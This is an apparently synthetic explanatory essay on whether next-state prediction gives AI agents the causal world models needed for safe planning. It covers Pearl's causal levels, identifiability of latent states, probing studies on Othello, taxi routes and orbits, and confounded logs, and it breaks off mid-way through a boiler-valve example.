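# Does next-state prediction give agents the causal understanding that safe planning needs?

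## What next-state prediction trains and what a safe planner asks

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by acting on an environment, such as a website, a company's servers or a robot's workbench. Developers increasingly train agents, or the models that assist them, on next-state prediction. The model receives a situation and an action and learns to predict what the environment will show next. Developers hope that a system that predicts the results of actions well has also learned what its actions cause, and can therefore avoid harmful ones. This isn't guaranteed, because what usually follows an action is sometimes different from what the action causes.

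### A migration that breaks billing

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy up its customer database. The agent is about to run a migration, a script that changes the database's structure, to rename the "email" column to "contact_email". A separate billing service still uses the old name. If the migration runs, the terminal prints "migration complete" and everything seems fine until two in the morning, when the nightly billing job can't find the column and sends no invoices.

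The *state* s is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, including the tables, the billing code, and the schedule of the nightly job. The agent never sees the whole state, only an *observation* o, here the text in the terminal. It keeps a *history* h of the observations and actions so far. An *action* a is whatever the agent does next, such as running the script. The *transition function* P(s′ | s, a) gives the true probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The agent's *policy* maps the history and the goal to an action. A *world model* is a learned approximation of the transition function that a person or a program can query about candidate actions.

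*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and models that output actions and observations together. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a broad definition, which covers any model that predicts or generates future states, from a narrow one, which requires the model to take an action as input and support reasoning about what that action would do. A planner needs a model that meets the narrow definition.

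The silence of the broken billing service is ordinary. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), which concerns language models that simulate software environments, gives an even simpler example in which deleting a file changes the state but may print nothing informative.

### The prediction loss

The training data are logged transitions. Somebody or something chose the actions in them (engineers, an older agent, a mixture), and the name for that chooser is the *behaviour policy*. Where states are lists of numbers, such as joint angles or server loads, the usual loss is the squared error summed over the log:

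L = Σ ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖²

Here f(s, a) is the model's predicted next state, and training adjusts the model's weights to make L small. The prediction that minimises this loss is the average of the states that followed a in s. That is awkward when outcomes are all-or-nothing, since the average of a working billing service and a broken one is a half-working service that never occurs. Models that output a probability distribution p avoid the problem. They minimise the negative log-likelihood of what the environment actually showed:

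L = −Σ log p(o′ | h, a)

For a text-based agent the observation o′ is a string of tokens (words or word fragments) x₁, …, xₙ. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the loss becomes

L = −Σ Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | h, a, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Next-state prediction applies next-token prediction, the objective used to pretrain language models, to the environment's response. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that enters an invalid date while booking a flight. The agent is trained to predict the resulting page, including the error message.

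With unlimited data, the best model under this loss reproduces the frequencies in the log: how often o′ followed when the behaviour policy took action a, whatever its reasons for taking it. The loss also weights outcomes by how often they occur, not by how much they matter. If one migration in a thousand breaks something and a model predicts a chance of one in ten thousand, the error raises the average loss by about 0.0014 per prediction, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing a single fair coin flip. A training run could easily leave an error that small uncorrected.

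### Three uses for the same prediction

The most direct use of next-state prediction is to train a separate model that a planner searches. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one for text that covers seven domains. In its software-engineering example, the agent runs a Python script, and the model has to reason through array sizes and memory allocation to predict the resulting out-of-memory error. A planner can query the model many times before acting. In the standard procedure, as Zhu describes it, the planner searches over action sequences of a fixed length, scores the predicted outcomes, executes only the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again from the new observation.

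Prediction can also serve as an auxiliary objective, an extra training target for the policy itself. Zhang and colleagues have the untuned policy propose several alternative actions at each state in a set of expert demonstrations. They execute these actions, record the results, and train the policy to predict them before training it on the expert's choices. The finished agent doesn't need to produce a forecast when it acts, and whatever it learned about consequences is stored in its weights.

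An agent can also write down its forecast before acting. For example, it might write that renaming a column may break billing, and so search the code for the old name first. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) cites an early version of this approach called RAP, a 2023 method that treats a language model's reasoning as planning with an internal world model. When the same model writes the forecast and then chooses the action, this is called *self-simulation*.

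These uses of next-state prediction differ considerably in how they help with safety. Engineers can test a separate world model on its own, and the planner is built to choose actions based on the model's output. Using prediction as an auxiliary training objective leaves no forecast to check. A written forecast is easy to read, but the agent's action need not follow from it.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

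The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied the vocabulary for distinguishing prediction from causation. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorts questions into three levels.

*Association*, P(y | x), is how likely y is when we observe x. For example, we can count log entries to find how often billing failed on nights when somebody ran a migration.

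*Intervention*, P(y | do(x)), concerns what happens when someone sets x from outside, whatever would normally have led to it. If the agent runs this migration tonight, will billing fail? The log can mislead here. Perhaps the company's engineers only ever ran migrations after a word with the billing team, which no log recorded, so logged migrations look safe. The agent has had no such word. (An unseen influence on both the action and its outcome, like that conversation, is a *confounder*.)

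*Counterfactual* questions, P(yₓ | x′, y′), are about what would have happened in a particular past case if the agent had acted differently. For example, if the migration ran and billing failed, would billing have worked that night had the agent held off? Answering this requires keeping everything else about that night the same. If the billing server's security certificate also expired at midnight, the answer is no, even though holding off generally helps billing.

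Pearl holds that questions at one level cannot be answered with information from a lower level alone, however large the dataset, and that changing the training objective does not help if the objective concerns only the observed data. Level-two questions can sometimes be answered by combining level-one data with assumptions about what causes what, such as the assumption that the log records every common cause of the action and the outcome.

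Machine-learning papers often use "counterfactual" more loosely than Pearl does. *Do-JEPA* (2026), a paper on world models that predict compressed representations, applies the word to a planner comparing what would happen if it took one action instead of another. In Pearl's terms, that is a comparison of two interventions, since nothing has happened yet that the answer must be consistent with. Yu and colleagues point out the same loose usage in titles they cite, and reserve the strict sense for questions that are answered by first inferring the actual random circumstances of a case and then holding them fixed. The data in *Do-JEPA* come closer to the strict sense than its description of planning does, because the procedure saves a full state and runs it forward twice with the same noise, once with the action and once with a reference action. This is possible in a simulator but not in a company's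 live database.

### The skeleton of a safe planner

A planner that puts safety before the task can be very simple in outline:

1. List candidate actions or short plans.
2. For each one, run the world model forward over the next H steps.
3. Discard every candidate whose predicted path breaks a safety condition with probability above some limit δ.
4. Of those left, take the one with the best predicted result for the task.
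5. If none are left, defer: stop and hand the decision to a person.

For the migration, the safety condition might be that every service working now still works tomorrow morning. The candidate plans might be to rename the column at once, to add a second column and keep the old one, or to search the code for uses of the old name. A planner with a good world model rejects the immediate rename. If a poor model predicts "migration complete", the planner accepts that harmful plan, even though the prediction is exactly right about the next observation.

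So the model has to predict the consequences accurately all the way to two in the morning, not just one step ahead. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists repeated application over many steps among the properties that distinguish a world model from a generic predictor. The model's output must also include whatever the safety condition is about. A model that predicts only terminal text can be used to check the billing service only if some later text would reveal the failure.

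Step 2 starts from the current state, which the agent has to infer from its history, including facts that no recent output has shown. The agent then has to predict the effect of an action that it sets itself, and the behaviour policy may seldom or never have taken the candidate actions of interest. What the model learned on a test server also has to hold on the live one. Steps 3 and 4 add a subtler requirement because the planner selects among predictions, and Yu and colleagues recall an established finding that planners tend to choose plans whose outcomes the model overestimates. Suppose twenty of the candidates are harmful and the model has a 2% chance of wrongly passing each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 33%, and step 4 will pick that plan if it is also the quickest way to finish the task.

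Other errors don't matter for planning. The model can get the wording of every log line wrong as long as it separates safe paths from unsafe ones and ranks the safe ones correctly. Yu and colleagues cite an older finding from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that one-step predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with how well an agent performs when it acts on the model.

A model is *causally faithful* if it predicts correctly under interventions, including actions that the training data rarely or never contained. This means that p(o′ | h, a) = P(o′ | h, do(a)) for every history the agent may reach and every action it may consider, and likewise for sequences of actions. This is a level-two property; the planner above never needs to know what would have happened on some past night. Faithfulness comes in degrees, since a model may be faithful for read-only commands but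 badly wrong about migrations. Kori and Russo (2026) write in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that a model fitted to logged actions qualifies, roughly, when every relevant action occurs in the data and no unmeasured factor drives both the action and the outcome. Otherwise, they call it "only a predictive conditional".

Ordinary test scores don't measure whether a model is causally faithful, and they can be higher for a model that isn't. If the engineers' checks made the logged migrations look safe but weren't recorded in the log, a model that predicts "safe" will beat a causally faithful model on new entries from the same log.

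### Two expectations

Some researchers expect enough training on prediction to yield causal knowledge. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that a transition model aligns with Pearl's do-operator "by construction" because it takes the action as an explicit input. This conclusion seems premature. A separate input for the action does not change which frequencies the model is trained to fit, and the paper grants that a world model trained only on passive data may learn spurious correlations.

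A better argument is that an agent that tries things out produces a record of interventions, not just of associations. Zhang and colleagues execute actions that the policy proposed from the visible state alone, so no hidden conversation with the billing team influences the choice. Language models can also get information about interventions from text. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, a conversation with Mackenzie (2023), Pearl acknowledged that the old restrictions no longer hold in the same way when the data are text, because text may already contain information about interventions and counterfactuals.

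*Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) adds experimental support. The researchers trained a small GPT-style network on text about artificial causal systems with linear effects and Gaussian noise. The network answered counterfactual questions about systems for which it had seen interventional data but no worked counterfactuals. The researchers could also decode a causal model from the network's internal activations, and altering that model changed the answers in predictable ways. They conclude that statistical prediction "may be sufficient" for causal models to emerge. However, the training text included interventions, and the systems all belonged to one simple mathematical family.

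Other researchers expect that causal structure has to be built in, or at least tested for. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2026) consider systems made of separate services, like the database and billing. An agent may often see a shipment follow a payment update and learn that sequence accurately, but still predict the wrong shipment status when it changes the payment itself. They prove that with a hidden common cause, even the best possible predictor of the logged data makes an error under intervention. In the linear case, its squared error is at least γ²‖Vμ‖² however much data it has, where γ is the strength of the hidden influence, V describes how that influence enters the downstream service, and μ is how far the intervention shifts the influence's average. They propose inferring which service affects which from repeated actions and responses, then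 building the predictor around that map.

At least one direct test also counts against the hope that networks learn causal structure from prediction alone. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (2026) examined a network trained only to predict the next step of a time series. The product of two weight matrices seemed to reveal which variables drove which, and early experiments suggested that the effect held across architectures and grew stronger with interventional data. Each of these claims turned out to be less robust than it first looked.

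Few people in this dispute deny that an agent's own experiments carry causal information, but they disagree about how far an agent can generalise from it. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning, which trains on interventions, reaches "level one and three-fourths". On his account, a machine can learn from many games that one chess move beats another, but cannot infer anything about a third move it has never tried, or about the joint effect of two actions it has only tried separately. Those who expect more from prediction think a large model trained on enough varied experience will generalise to the third move anyway. A planner facing a migration that nobody has run before depends on their being right.

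## Whether prediction recovers the hidden state of the world

An agent has to work out the current state from its observations before it can plan safely. Researchers usually write z for the hidden state and x = g(z) for the observation, where g is whatever turns z into x, such as a camera or a logging system. The agent knows neither z nor g. Training produces an *encoder* f that turns each observation into a list of numbers, which researchers hope will match z.

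### Why snapshots are not enough

Suppose z is a pair of numbers, such as the angles of a robot arm's two joints, and that over many observations the pairs form a round Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud centred on zero. Now rotate each point about the centre by an amount proportional to its distance from the centre. Each point stays at the same distance, and the cloud is equally dense in every direction, so the distribution does not change. An encoder that returns the rotated pairs therefore fits the distribution as well as one that returns the true angles, and no number of separate snapshots is enough to tell the two encoders apart.

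*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) includes a swirl like this among its test cases. The general result dates from 1999, when Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that a nonlinear mixture of independent variables doesn't determine those variables without further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues made a similar point about deep networks in 2019. Researchers instead look for *identifiability* under stated assumptions, meaning that every model that perfectly fits the training objective agrees with the truth, up to a known ambiguity.

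Time is one source of extra information. A robot arm moves only a little between two video frames, so its successive states lie close together. The swirl rotates points by different angles depending on their distance from the centre, which moves some neighbouring states further apart. An objective that compares successive observations can therefore penalise the swirl.

### What pairs of observations can recover

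LeJEPA, a training method that Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, makes this comparison. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a family of models that predict the encoding of an observation rather than its pixels.) Write h(z) = f(g(z)) for the encoder's output when the hidden state is z, and z′ for the state one step later. The objective has two parts:

minimise E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² while keeping h(z) ~ N(0, I)

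The first part pulls the encodings of neighbouring observations together. An encoder could satisfy this part alone by outputting the same numbers for every observation, which would be useless. The second part prevents this by requiring the encodings to follow a standard Gaussian distribution.

This kind of prediction involves no action, and the forecast is only that the next encoding will be close to the current one. Klindt and colleagues tried adding a learned predictor in a world with eight hidden variables, and it made little difference. The recovery score was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a small neural network.

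Their main theorem concerns a simple world in which the N hidden variables are independent standard Gaussians. At each step every variable keeps a fraction of its old value and picks up fresh noise η:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's value at one step and its value at the next. The second part of the objective fixes the variance of the encodings, so making successive encodings close is the same as making them highly correlated. Expanding the square turns the loss into 2N − 2Σ E[hᵢ(z′) hᵢ(z)], where hᵢ is the i-th number in the encoding.

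The feature of z that stays most correlated from one step to the next is z itself, with a correlation of 0.9 when ρ = 0.9. The purely quadratic feature (z² − 1)/√2 has a correlation of only 0.81, because squaring z also squares the fraction that carries over. A cubic feature has a correlation of 0.729, and in general a degree-d feature has a correlation of ρ^d. (The exact features are the Hermite polynomials, which do for Gaussian variables what sine waves do for periodic signals.) Every encoding is a combination of these features, and its correlation is the average of theirs, weighted by how much of the variance each carries. An even mix of linear and quadratic, for example, has a correlation of 0.855. Any nonlinearity lowers the correlation, so the best encoder is linear.

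By the theorem, an encoder of any architecture has a loss of at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The researchers verified their proofs in the proof checker Lean, assuming some standard background results.

Real training stops short of the minimum, so they also prove an approximate version. Let δ be the excess loss, let ε measure how far the covariance of the encodings is from the identity matrix, and set D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)). Then for some rotation Q,

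E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)²

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.12, which is small when each variable has variance 1. Raising ρ to 0.99 with the same δ and ε raises the bound to about 1.8, which is almost uninformative for a two-joint arm. A low loss is therefore weaker evidence that a model has recovered the hidden state when successive observations are nearly identical.

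Klindt and colleagues prove that, among worlds with independent variables, an unchanging overall distribution and additive noise, only those with Gaussian variables guarantee recovery up to a linear map. With other distributions, the most persistent feature of a variable is a stretched version of it, which preserves the order of its values but not the distances between them. They defend the Gaussian assumption by arguing that task-relevant variables often add up many small influences, which tends to make them Gaussian, though they call this and a related point "arguments rather than evidence". This argument doesn't help much with software, where a variable may be binary, such as whether a column exists.

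Their most telling experiment used images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the arm's positions came from the Gaussian process above, the encoder recovered the joint angles with an R² of up to 0.95 (1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than guessing the average). When the images came instead from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards targets, the total R² never rose above 0.5, and with consecutive frames a linear readout of the second joint was no better than guessing. The arm and the rendering were the same in both cases, but the change in behaviour policy violated several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which violation lowered the R². Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with something close to a random walk.

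### A rotation is harmless until a rule names a variable

A rotation Q leaves distances unchanged, so ‖Qz − Qz*‖ = ‖z − z*‖. If a planner's cost is the distance to a goal z*, and the goal and the current observation pass through the same encoder, planning doesn't require knowing Q. Klindt and colleagues prove more generally that if the costs don't change under rotation, planning in the learned space gives the same best plan, at the same cost, as planning in the true space. The theorem assumes the effects of actions are known, but a real agent would have to learn them.

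Safety conditions are often not of this kind, because they single out one variable. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, give the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a knife. Let z₁ be the cup's position and z₂ the knife's, and suppose the encoder has rotated them by 45 degrees, so that the learned variables are

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

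A monitor that treats u₂ as the knife will raise an alarm when only the cup moves. Worse, if the robot pushes the cup and the knife the same distance together, u₂ doesn't change and the monitor raises no alarm. The planner's distances to the goal are all correct in both cases.

If engineers had accurate labels for the knife's position in about as many images as there are hidden variables, they could solve for the direction that corresponds to the knife. Without labels, the distribution of the encodings doesn't help, because it is round and rotating it doesn't change it. Zheng and colleagues instead use which parts of the observation each variable affects, a set they call the variable's *footprint*. Suppose the cup affects patches 1, 2 and 3 of the image and the knife affects patches 3 and 4, which makes five links between variables and patches. After the 45-degree rotation, each learned variable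 affects all four patches, which makes eight links. DSReg searches over rotations for the one with the fewest links.

They prove that this search recovers each variable up to a signed permutation, so the variables are no longer mixed, though their order may change and their signs may flip. The proof requires that no two variables have the same footprint, and that the effects of different variables don't cancel in a way that hides a link. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another. The method starts from a representation that is already correct up to a rotation, so if LeJEPA supplied that representation, the result also depends on LeJEPA's assumptions. Someone must still work out which recovered variable represents the knife.

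### When the observation leaves something out

An encoder can only recover what its inputs contain, and terminal text may leave out the fact that matters. *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to reason about such gaps. It defines a state by the answers to a fixed set of questions, where a question is anything one could measure. Two situations with the same answers to every question count as the same state. Training uses the answers to some questions as inputs and the answers to others as prediction targets.

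Suppose an encoder gives the same output for two states whose target answers differ by some amount. The predictor then has to make the same forecast for both, so it must be wrong by at least half that amount on one of them. Good prediction therefore forces the encoder to keep apart any states whose target answers differ, but it puts no pressure on the encoder to separate states whose target answers agree. To measure what the targets leave open, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues define ω(r) as the largest possible difference between two states whose target answers agree to within r. If L is the smallest prediction error that an encoder's output allows, and R is the smallest error in recovering the full state, then

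L ≤ R ≤ ω(2L)

In the migration example, suppose the only training target is the next terminal message. That message is "migration complete" whether or not billing is about to fail, so ω(0) is already large, and the encoder can score perfectly without separating the two cases. If the targets include the billing log from the following morning, low error on that log requires the encoder to separate them. It can do this only if something in the agent's history distinguishes them, for instance because the agent has searched the billing code.

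Adding targets improves recovery slowly. For states that can vary in roughly d independent ways, part of the bound on the recovery error shrinks like m^(−1/(2d)) as the number of well-chosen targets m grows. Halving that part takes 4^d times as many targets, or 64 times as many for d = 3. The errors in these theorems are also worst cases over all states, whereas a training loss is an average, in which rare states have little weight.

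A camera image leaves out speed. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested how this affects three existing world models that predict in an encoded space: DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, which builds on LeJEPA. The three small simulated tasks were a pendulum, a pole on a cart and the two-joint arm. They call a model faithful if it keeps all the information about the state and its forecast for an action matches the encoding of what happens after that action. To test the second condition, they ran each model forward on a recorded series of actions and compared its forecast with the encoding of the real outcome, scoring a perfect match as 100%.

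On the cart task, TD-MPC2 scored 97% after ten steps when it received the true positions and speeds, but only 30% when it received images. Supplying the true speeds alongside the images at the start raised the score to 81%. Missing speed information wasn't the only problem, however. In another experiment, LeWM received the full state scrambled by an invertible function, which removes no information. It solved the task with zero or one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three. Identifiability theorems describe the best possible encoder, and this experiment suggests that training may not find it even in a very small world.

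Task scores didn't reveal these failures, because TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could do a task well even when their forecasts were poor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that had learned about reward and had a planner use the forecasts alone. Performance dropped sharply on the pendulum and cart tasks with image inputs. That is worrying for a planner that checks safety, because the check relies on the forecasts, without the parts that had been compensating for their errors. The tasks are all simple and deterministic, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the results as counterexamples, not as a survey of what world models can do.

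### Board games and taxi routes

Researchers can also test recovery with sequence models by choosing a world with known rules, training a network to predict the next step, and checking what it has learned. The best-known early case is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. They trained transformers (the architecture behind language models) on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing them a board. The networks nearly always predicted legal moves. A *probe*, a small model trained to read a quantity off a network's internal activations, could also reconstruct the board. Many people took this as evidence that predicting sequences produces a model of the world behind them.

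*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) argues that such tests are too easy. It proves that, in a world with finitely many states, a model that identifies exactly the legal next moves in every situation has recovered the world's rules. However, getting the legal moves almost right guarantees very little. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, and keeps no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It can make an illegal move only when a column is full. The broken billing service is similar, since a safe and an unsafe state can look alike for many steps before they diverge.

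They therefore propose two tests that use longer continuations. The *compression* test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same state. The *distinction* test checks whether the model finds the continuations that are possible from one state but not from another.

Their main experiment used Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. A route was an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest", and each network learned to predict the next turn. One network trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. At test time, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, as if the driver had met a detour, and let the network continue.

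| Training routes | Number of routes | Top predicted turn is legal | Compression | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

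All three networks score almost perfectly on the usual measure, the share of turns that are legal (the 100% figures are rounded). But forcing a detour on one turn in ten makes nearly every route fail for the two networks trained on efficient driving. The random-walk network also had the most data, but quantity alone doesn't explain the gap, because the noisy-path network had about ten times as many routes as the shortest-path one and did no better. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unexpected moves on it, while one trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly. As with the robot arm, data from purposeful behaviour revealed less about the world than data from aimless behaviour.

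They also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across the city. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion by looking inside that same network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the network's activations whether the taxi was there. They then tested whether the network represented the streets by inserting the internal pattern for one intersection, feeding in a legal turn, and recording which intersection's pattern grew the most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and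 in the top five for 93%. They also found an internal signal for the direction of the destination. Removing it left the turns legal but made the network bad at reaching distant destinations.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network produces wrong routes despite having a map because it loses track of where the taxi is. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their patterns overlap. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far off, the signal for the current position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can replace it. Such situations make up 0.1% of the states in training and 5.4% in the route-drawing test. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference eliminated much of the probability of an illegal turn. The earlier control experiment used random errors, which don't imitate slips that cluster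 in this way, so it doesn't settle whether the network has a map.

The two studies agree about the behaviour, and on either account a planner that relied on this network would get bad routes. Their disagreement affects how to fix the network, since one with a good map and poor tracking may need longer training routes or an external record of position rather than a new map. The evidence for a good map comes from the random-walk network, which was the most robust of the three, so the shortest-path networks may not have one.

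Another response is to train networks to predict several steps ahead instead of one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes a network's internal states more similar for different histories that lead to the same future, which is the property the compression test measures. It can also create false shortcuts. In a toy world where the only paths were A→C→E and B→D→E, training on two steps strengthened the link from A to D, a step that never occurred in the data, because C and D both lead to E. A planner could mistake that shortcut for a real option. Zhong and colleagues add a penalty that ties each long-range forecast to the internal state the network later reaches, and report fewer such shortcuts.

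### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict accurately by using a different regularity from the one researchers had in mind. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small sample of the true gravitational forces and tested it on the rest. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have done this easily, because force depends only on the masses and the distance between the bodies.

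The force predictions were poor. The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law the predictions followed. Under the true law, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². For one sample of solar systems, the search returned cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve the distance r, and it returned a different formula for each of the other samples. The same search found the correct law every time they applied it to a model that had access to the true state.

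They ran a related test on Othello, training a network that already predicted moves to output the whole board. The boards it produced were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the correct boards. The network had kept as much of the board as next-move prediction requires. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi network, which represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly. They regard this as useful, since confusing two such intersections still produces a legal turn. It could be harmful for a safety check, because two database states that permit exactly the same commands may differ in whether one of those commands breaks billing.

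*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit result to choices in the training set-up. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing built in to represent which tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors wouldn't compound. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

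In a transformer given 100 past positions, a linear probe recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.9. In one given only two, the probe recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. The network with 100 positions was fitting an ellipse to the past and continuing the curve, as Kepler did, while the network with two was computing a force, as Newton did. So a transformer can learn Newton's law from orbits, at least when the central mass is always the same, as it was here. But the researchers already knew that two positions are enough to determine the next one, and they supplied part of the answer by limiting the input to two.

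The ellipse-fitting network also made the better predictions, because using many past positions averages out noise. Anyone choosing the network with the lower prediction error would have picked the one without the force law. That is the right choice for undisturbed orbits. But when a spacecraft fires its engine, it leaves the ellipse its past positions lie on, so continuing that ellipse gives the wrong answer, while a force law still applies once the engine stops. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model needs the underlying mechanism to handle situations far outside its training data, though they didn't test this.

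### Planning rules from lists of actions

*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) reports the most encouraging result for planning. STRIPS is a classic notation for planning problems. It represents a state as a set of true facts, and lists the facts each action requires, makes true and makes false. For example, to stack block A on block B, a gripper must be holding A, and B must have nothing on top. Afterwards, A is on B and the gripper is empty.

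The researchers trained transformers on 100,000 action sequences from each of five domains, including block stacking, package delivery and sliding-tile puzzles. The networks learned to predict whether each action was possible given the ones before it, without ever seeing the intermediate states. To extract the rules, the researchers chose a test action for each fact and used the network to predict whether that action would be possible at each point in a sequence. This gave them a list of the facts that were true before and after every action, which they used to work out what each action requires and changes. They then gave the extracted rules to an ordinary planning program.

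Standard transformers did well on sequences of the length they had trained on and badly on longer ones. In block stacking, a standard network classified 99% of the training sequences correctly but only 24% of test sequences up to four times as long. Rules extracted from its predictions on short sequences still solved every planning problem in the test, while rules extracted from long sequences solved none. A variant with stick-breaking attention, which gives priority to the most recent relevant action, scored above 99% on the long sequences and gave correct rules from either length.

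This fits what Beckmann and colleagues found in the taxi network. In both cases the network had learned the local rules well but failed when it had to track the state for a long time. Extracting the rules and giving them to a program that tracks the state exactly avoids this failure. Engineers can also read and check the extracted rules before an agent acts on them.

However, the training data made learning much easier. The test actions named every fact in advance and showed whether it was true at the end of each sequence, which removed the problem of matching learned variables to facts. The worlds were deterministic and had fewer than 100 facts. Núñez-Molina and colleagues chose actions at random and labelled the impossible ones, about half of those attempted, which gave the networks constant evidence about what each action requires. By contrast, a log of competent engineers at work contains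 few impossible commands and hardly any disastrous ones.

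## Whether prediction recovers the effects of actions

An agent that knows the current state still has to predict how its actions will change that state. A planner needs P(s′ | h, do(a)), but training on a log gives P(s′ | h, a).

### When plain prediction is enough

The two probabilities are equal if three conditions hold.

*Consistency* requires the logged action to be the same as the action the planner would take. It fails if the log records both clean shutdowns and power cuts as "restart the server", but the agent can only cut the power.

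There must also be *no confounder given the history*, meaning that once we know h, the behaviour policy's choice of action gives no further information about what each action would lead to.

*Coverage* requires the behaviour policy to have some chance, in every history, of taking each action the planner might consider there.

Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, prove the equality for robots that handle objects. Let u stand for whatever the history leaves hidden, such as the weight of a block the robot is about to push. Then

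P(s′ | h, a) = Σᵤ P(s′ | h, u, a) P(u | h, a)

P(s′ | h, do(a)) = Σᵤ P(s′ | h, u, a) P(u | h)

The two sums differ only in the last factor. If the behaviour policy chose its action from h alone, perhaps with some added randomness, then the action gives no further information about u, which makes the last factors, and therefore the sums, equal. Hidden facts don't by themselves make predictions of an action's effects wrong. A robot that can't sense a block's weight can learn the effects of pushing from the log of another robot that couldn't sense it either. Its forecast will correctly average over light and heavy blocks.

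*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) illustrates the conditions with boats. An autopilot that steers from the same camera images the world model receives, with some random variation, introduces no confounder. A skipper who feels the current and steers against it introduces one, because the current affects both the steering and where the boat ends up. An autopilot that never turns hard introduces no confounder, but its log doesn't cover hard turns.

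The same paper proves that, when the conditions hold, ordinary squared-error training recovers the average outcome of each action under intervention, without special causal methods. Statisticians often correct for uneven data by giving rare actions more weight, but with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, such weights don't change which predictor is best.

This is encouraging for logs of AI agents. A language agent chooses its action from the text in its context, so a world model trained on the same complete text should have no hidden confounders. That is no longer guaranteed if developers shorten the text to save memory, since the part they cut may have influenced the action. Logs of human engineers are riskier because engineers can act on information that was never recorded, as in the example of the conversation with the billing team.

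### A valve that seems to cause bursts

Suppose the pressure in a boiler is high on half of all shifts, and only the human operator can see the gauge. The operator opens a relief valve on 90% of high-pressure shifts and 10% of the others. The boiler bursts only at high pressure, with a probability of 20% if the valve is open and 80% if it is shut. On average, 1,000 shifts look like this:

| Pressure | Valve | Shifts | Bursts |
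|---|---|---|---|
| High | Opened | 450 | 90 |
| High | Left shut | 50 | 40 |
| Normal | Opened | 50 | 0 |
| Normal | Left shut | 450 | 0 |

The log records the valve's position and the bursts but not the pressure. A perfect predictor of this log gives an 18% chance of a burst after opening the valve (90 out of 500) and 8% after leaving it shut (40 out of 500). Opening the valve looks dangerous because the operator mostly opens it when a burst is already likely.

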